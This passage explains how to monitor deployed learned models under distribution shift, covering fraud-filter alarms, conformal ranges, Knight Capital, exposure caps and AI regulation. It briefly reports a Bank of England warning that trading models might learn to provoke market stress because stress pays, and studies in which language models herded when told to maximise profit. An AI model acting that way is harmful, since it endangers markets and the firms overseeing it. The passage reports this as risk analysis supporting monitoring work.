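A change in inputs may come from a fault in the bank's own systems. If the share of payments with no recorded country jumps from 1% to 10%, customers may be paying in a new way, or a data feed may have broken. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce both kinds of change on older data with known outcomes to estimate how well the model is performing now and how much a repair would help. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates. But the method relies on old outcomes, so it can't reproduce a tactic criminals have only just invented.

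### How long an alarm takes

Suppose the filter lets through 500 payments a day of one risky type, and 2% of them are fraudulent. Investigators check a random 50 of the 500 after the money has been sent. Then the fraud rate rises to 3%.

With n checked payments, chance alone gives the observed rate a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.98/n). The rise of one percentage point equals two standard deviations when

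n = 4 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² = 784.

At 50 checks a day, 784 checks take 16 days. Even then, if the true rate is 3%, the observed rate will fall below the alarm level about half the time, because the alarm level is also 3%. A more dependable alarm takes much longer. The table assumes that each missed fraud costs the bank £2,000.

| Chance of detecting the rise | Checks needed | Days | Extra frauds among all payments | Extra loss |
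|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 784 | 16 | 80 | £160,000 |
| 80% | 1,794 | 36 | 180 | £360,000 |
| 99% | 4,580 | 92 | 460 | £920,000 |

The loss depends on all 500 payments a day, not only on the 50 that investigators check. At the usual 2%, the bank misses 10 frauds a day and loses £1.82 million over a 91-day quarter. A £2 million limit would leave £180,000 to spare, enough to cover only the first row.

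The bank can turn this into an exposure limit. With a 36-day delay, it should expect 910 ordinary frauds in the quarter and 180 extra ones. To stay within £2 million, the average loss per fraud has to be at most £2 million/1,090, or about £1,830, so the bank needs to cap the size of these payments. If it accepts only a 1% risk of breaching its limit, it can't count on this alarm, because 92 days is longer than the quarter. It should then assume that the higher rate lasts the whole quarter, which lowers the maximum average loss to about £1,470. The cap should be a little lower still, in case losses are higher than expected.

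These figures assume a single test at a date fixed in advance. A team that repeats the same test every morning will get far more false alarms, because it gives chance a new opportunity each day. Sequential change detection is designed for repeated checking. One of the oldest methods, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running score:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ).

For each fraudulent payment, w is log(0.03/0.02), or about +0.405. For each honest one, it is log(0.97/0.98), or about −0.010. The score tends to drift back to zero while the fraud rate is 2% and to climb when the rate is 3%.

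With an alarm at a score of 3, a standard approximation gives one false alarm per 9,700 checks, or roughly one every six months. Detecting a rise in the rate to 3% takes about 980 checks, or 20 days, while detecting a jump to 10% takes only about two days. Setting the alarm at a score of 2 would cut the 20 days to 11 but cause a false alarm about every 55 days. The bank could use both levels, doubling its random checks when the score reaches 2 and lowering the payment cap when it reaches 3.

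### Harmful and harmless shifts

Many changes in the data are harmless, and a team that gets an alarm for each of them will soon ignore its alarms. Newer methods therefore test whether the model's performance has got worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the model's average error since launch (the running test risk) and compares it with the average error under conditions where the model is known to work well. The aim is to find real problems quickly while keeping the false alarm rate below a chosen level.

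An average taken since launch can be slow to react. Suppose the filter ran for 200 days at a 2% fraud rate before the rate rose to 3%, and the bank wants an alarm when the running average exceeds 2.5%. The alarm would take another 200 days to go off, even if the bank knew the outcome of every payment. The bank should therefore restart the average regularly or run a faster test alongside it.

"Prediction-powered" refers to a way of stretching a small number of labels:

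estimated harm = average predicted harm in all cases + average of (actual − predicted harm) in checked cases.

Suppose a second model predicts that 2.4% of recent payments were fraudulent, but the actual rate in the checked sample was 0.5 percentage points higher than the model predicted. Adding the difference gives an estimate of 2.9%. If the second model predicts well, this estimate is less noisy than one based on the checked payments alone. If criminals fool the second model as easily as they fool the filter, it does little to improve the estimate, and the bank still has to rely on its 50 checks a day.

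Other methods use bets to allow continuous checking. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and bets, at fair odds, that the data have changed. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1%, however often anyone looks. The team can therefore raise an alarm at £100 without planning a test date. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a version by Prinster and colleagues (2025) that adjusts to mild changes in inputs and detects harmful ones quickly. This version also helps to identify whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed or the inputs have become extreme. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a model to estimate the deployed model's errors and use these estimates in place of outcomes.

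D3M, a method from *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), also works without outcomes. It samples alternative versions of the model's last stage and looks for ones that strongly disagree with the deployed model on new inputs. Unusually strong disagreement suggests that the known data are no longer enough to determine the right answer. The team chooses the false alarm rate, and the method provably detects harmful changes under certain assumptions about the shift and the true outcomes. Those assumptions are hard to justify when criminals cause the shift. If they learn to make stolen-card payments look exactly like ordinary shopping, the alternative models will agree with the filter's wrong answers.

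*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation* criticises these recent detectors for raising an alarm without linking it to what an organisation should do next. This step is easy to forget, so before launch the team should write down who receives each alarm, what that person must do and how many hours they have to do it. Retraining is one possible response, but it is rarely the fastest.

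### Prediction ranges that widen after errors

A fund can also have its model produce a range along with each forecast. Conformal prediction builds this range from the model's past errors. If 90% of past forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the actual return, the range is the new forecast plus or minus 2 points. The range is reliable if the order of the data doesn't matter, so that the next error is as likely to be large as any earlier one. This condition fails when the market has just changed.

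Adaptive conformal inference corrects the range as results arrive. As *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) explains, the method learns each true outcome with a delay, such as one step later. It then updates the miss rate that it uses to set the next range:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is the speed of adjustment, and err is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which widens the range, and each success raises αₜ by 0.001. One miss therefore cancels nine successes, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 10%.

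Adaptive conformal ranges do well in simple tests. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), the target was for ranges to contain 90% of outcomes. After a sudden change in the average, standard conformal ranges contained only about 84%, while adaptive ones stayed close to the target. Using only a recent window of errors didn't help in that experiment, as those ranges contained 81%.

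Average coverage can still hide a bad period. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) simulated an abrupt change and found that existing adaptive methods covered between 91% and 96% of outcomes over the whole run. But within a moving window of 250 steps, their coverage strayed from the target after the change. A new version that also revises its earlier predictions stayed closer to the target.

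In a more realistic test, *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) used adaptive ranges to forecast hourly scores of AI agents. After a new release of Windsurf, a coding tool, the ranges widened by 35% within six hours and settled again over 48 hours. In quiet periods they were only 8% wider than standard ranges. One release is weak evidence, though the ranges also widened at weekends and during holidays, when there was less social media activity to score.

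The fund could use the range to set the size of its position. Suppose it wants to lose no more than £200,000 on nine days out of ten. If the bottom of the range is a 2% loss, the fund can hold £10 million. If the range widens so that the bottom is a 4% loss, it has to cut its position to £5 million.

This reduces risk after errors have occurred, but the guarantee is weak over a single year. Gibbs and Candès, who introduced the method in 2021, proved that if α starts at 10%, the actual miss rate after T steps differs from the target by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT). Over 250 trading days, this bound is 36 percentage points with γ = 0.01. It falls to under 8 points with γ = 0.05, but the ranges then fluctuate more. The guarantee also doesn't limit how far outcomes can fall outside the range. A rival who knows how the fund sets its positions could wait to act until a calm period, when the range is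 narrow and the position is large.

### How a competitor defeats the calculation

The 16-day delay assumes that harm rises to 3% and stays there, but criminals can do their damage much faster. Suppose a gang finds a gap in the filter and sends 400 fraudulent payments in one afternoon. Even if the next day's random checks show a large rise and the bank closes the gap, it has already lost £800,000, over four times what it had to spare.

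A patient gang can do even more damage by raising the fraud rate only slightly. If the rate rises by δ, the bank must check about 0.0784/δ² payments to detect the change at two standard deviations. Those payments will include about 0.0784/δ extra frauds, a number that grows as δ shrinks.

| Rise in fraud rate | Days until the alarm | Extra frauds among all payments | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
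| 1 percentage point | 16 | 78 | £157,000 |
| 0.4 points | 98 | 196 | £392,000 |
| 0.1 points | 1,568 | 784 | £1,568,000 |

A gang that steals a tenth as fast can take ten times as much before the alarm goes off. The filter and the customers would change several times over the four years in the last row, so the bank might never notice the theft. Better statistics can shorten the delay somewhat, but any alarm sensitive enough to catch a very small rise will also go off for ordinary variation, so the bank has to decide how much slow theft it can tolerate.

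Law-abiding competitors can also cause this problem. The American property website Zillow ran a business called Zillow Offers, which bought homes directly from their owners with the help of a pricing model and then resold them. In November 2021 Zillow announced it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had written down the value of its homes by $304 million in the third quarter, when it bought about 9,700 homes and sold only about 3,000.

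Owners could choose whether and when to accept an offer, and they knew things about their homes that were missing from a model's data. Suppose a company uses a model's valuations to offer £300,000 for each of 100 homes. Half are worth £280,000 because of damp or noisy neighbours, and half are worth £320,000. The model is right on average, so it would look unbiased in a backtest on all 100. But if all 50 owners of the worse homes accept and only 10 of the others do, the company overpays by an average of about £13,000 per home.

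Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the loss on the difficulty of forecasting house prices. Price growth had slowed that summer because of changes in the wider market, but it isn't possible to tell from public figures how much of the loss came from owners accepting the most generous offers. A company sees either problem in resale prices only months later, when it sells the homes, but it can see within days how many owners accept its offers. If more owners start accepting while the pricing formula stays the same, the formula may have become too generous. A cap on the number of unsold homes would also have limited the loss, whichever explanation was right.

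### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost control of the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges. This was an extreme example of losses growing faster than people could notice them, though neither learning nor competitors were involved. The SEC's findings are in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

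Knight had written new code for its eight order-routing servers, but a technician failed to install it on one of them. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it on. The old function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and had never retested the function.

The server therefore kept sending orders. From 212 small customer orders, it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of bets against other shares. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

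Knight had warnings and limits, but they were not connected to anything that could stop the orders. In the last hour and a half or so before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, which the positions would have passed in about a second at that morning's average pace. But the limit didn't block orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

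While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those as well. The company had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Reverting to the previous version is a common emergency plan for learned models too, and it needs as much testing as the new version does.

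### Limits that don't wait for an alarm

A cap on exposure limits losses even if nobody has understood the problem yet. If a fund has £10 million, holds at most £2 million of it in shares and doesn't borrow or bet against shares, it will lose no more than 10% even if every share halves in value. The fund still has to assume how far shares could fall, but it doesn't have to forecast when or why. It also gives up most of the profit the other £8 million might have earned in shares.

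The cap should cover speed as well as size. For the bank, a limit of five unusually large payments an hour to new recipients would have spread the gang's 400 payments over more than three days, but it would have delayed some honest customers. The cap also has to apply to the total. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, points out in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that when software splits a large order into small ones, limits on the small orders aren't enough. ESMA distinguishes soft blocks, which warn traders but let them continue, from hard blocks, which traders can't override on their own.

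Staged release limits the harm from a new version and may not slow detection. Suppose the bank uses its new filter on only 50 of the 500 daily payments and has investigators check all 50. It still needs 16 days to collect 784 checks, but in that time a rise to 3% causes about 8 extra frauds instead of 80. With only 5 payments a day, the same test would take 157 days. Criminals may also ignore a small release, so the bank should keep its caps in place when it expands the release.

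When the learned model has to stop, the bank needs a fallback, such as applying a few fixed rules and sending more payments to investigators. Such rules are easier to understand, but they block more honest customers or miss more fraud. Criminals who know that a flood of suspicious payments makes the bank switch to a weaker filter may also cause the flood on purpose. The bank should therefore lower its payment caps whenever it uses the fallback.

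People should be able to shut a system down, but they can't be the only safeguard. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, define AI agents partly by how much less often people check on them than they act, so errors can build up between checks. If people must approve every action, they stop reading the requests carefully after hundreds of harmless ones. For fast systems, it makes more sense for software to stop automatically at a limit and for a person to decide whether to restart it. An unnecessary stop loses some business, but reacting too slowly could lead to losses as large as Knight's.

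### When everyone stops at once

A limit that protects one firm can harm the wider market. If many funds have shutdown procedures that sell all their holdings, one fund's sales can trigger another's, as in the earlier example of the four funds. A fund should therefore cancel its open orders at once but reduce its holdings gradually. It can only sell gradually if it hasn't borrowed so much that its lenders force it to sell.

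Stopping can also do damage. If market makers all withdraw at the same moment, nobody is left to trade with. A firm can limit this by setting different stopping thresholds for different strategies, so that it slows down in steps.

Exchanges can pause trading for everyone, as they did for five seconds in the Flash Crash of 2010. A pause gives people time to check prices and find buyers, but traders who expect one may hurry to sell before it begins. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading across the market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market that day and again on 7 January, after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities then suspended it. Chinese shares were already falling, so the episode doesn't show how much the rule added to the fall, but it does suggest that setting two thresholds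 so close together is a bad idea.

Central banks worry that AI could make such coordinated reactions more common. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and amplify shocks. It also said that trading models could learn to make market stress more likely because stress is profitable. The committee was describing possible risks and was not reporting trading it had observed.

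Experiments in Hansen and Lee's *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (US Federal Reserve, 2025) are somewhat more reassuring. They repeated classic studies of herding with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than people had, but they could also herd when explicitly guided to maximise profit. Neither piece of evidence is enough to show whether a firm's shutdown rules are safe for the market. To find out, the firm has to simulate many firms using the same rules.

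### Rules in force

The strictest requirements apply to trading. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers investment firms that trade by algorithm, whether or not the algorithm learns, and the UK has kept a version of it. Before launching an algorithm, a firm must limit its prices, order sizes, positions and the number of markets it trades on. The Commission also expects firms to set cautious limits at first and monitor the algorithm more closely during that period.

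During trading, the firm must block orders that exceed its limits and generate alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch off until a designated person turns it back on. The firm must also be able to cancel all its open orders immediately and shut down an algorithm without creating disorder in the market. These rules address most of the failures at Knight.

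ESMA's briefing of February 2026 applies the same rules to AI. It isn't binding, but it describes what supervisors should look for. ESMA says a firm should consider new tests after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

The EU's AI Act adds monitoring duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers must collect data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime and, where relevant, analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The duty to analyse interactions is unusual because it could cover systems adapting to each other in ways that ordinary accuracy checks miss. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

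According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, organisations that use a high-risk system must monitor it. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Financial firms can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

Most of this does not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Cooley, 2026). According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the postponement covers the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and users. Article 72 is in a different chapter and formally applies already, but it will have little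 practical effect until the requirements it is meant to monitor apply.

Even then, the rules might not cover the fund or the bank. ESMA notes that the Act doesn't currently treat AI trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. The Act does list credit scoring, but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It describes good practice as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change, and having procedures for responding if it doesn't. It also advises banks to consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. The guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank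 merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

The guidance would cover the bank's fraud filter if the bank were American and large enough, but it excludes generative and agentic AI because these are changing quickly. The regulators plan to ask for information about such models, according to KPMG (2026). Until they go further, an American bank that runs a trading agent on a language model has to design its own monitoring. The orders the agent sends, however, are already regulated. Since 2011, brokers with direct access to American exchanges have had to use controls that block orders above preset financial limits. The SEC found that Knight had broken this rule.
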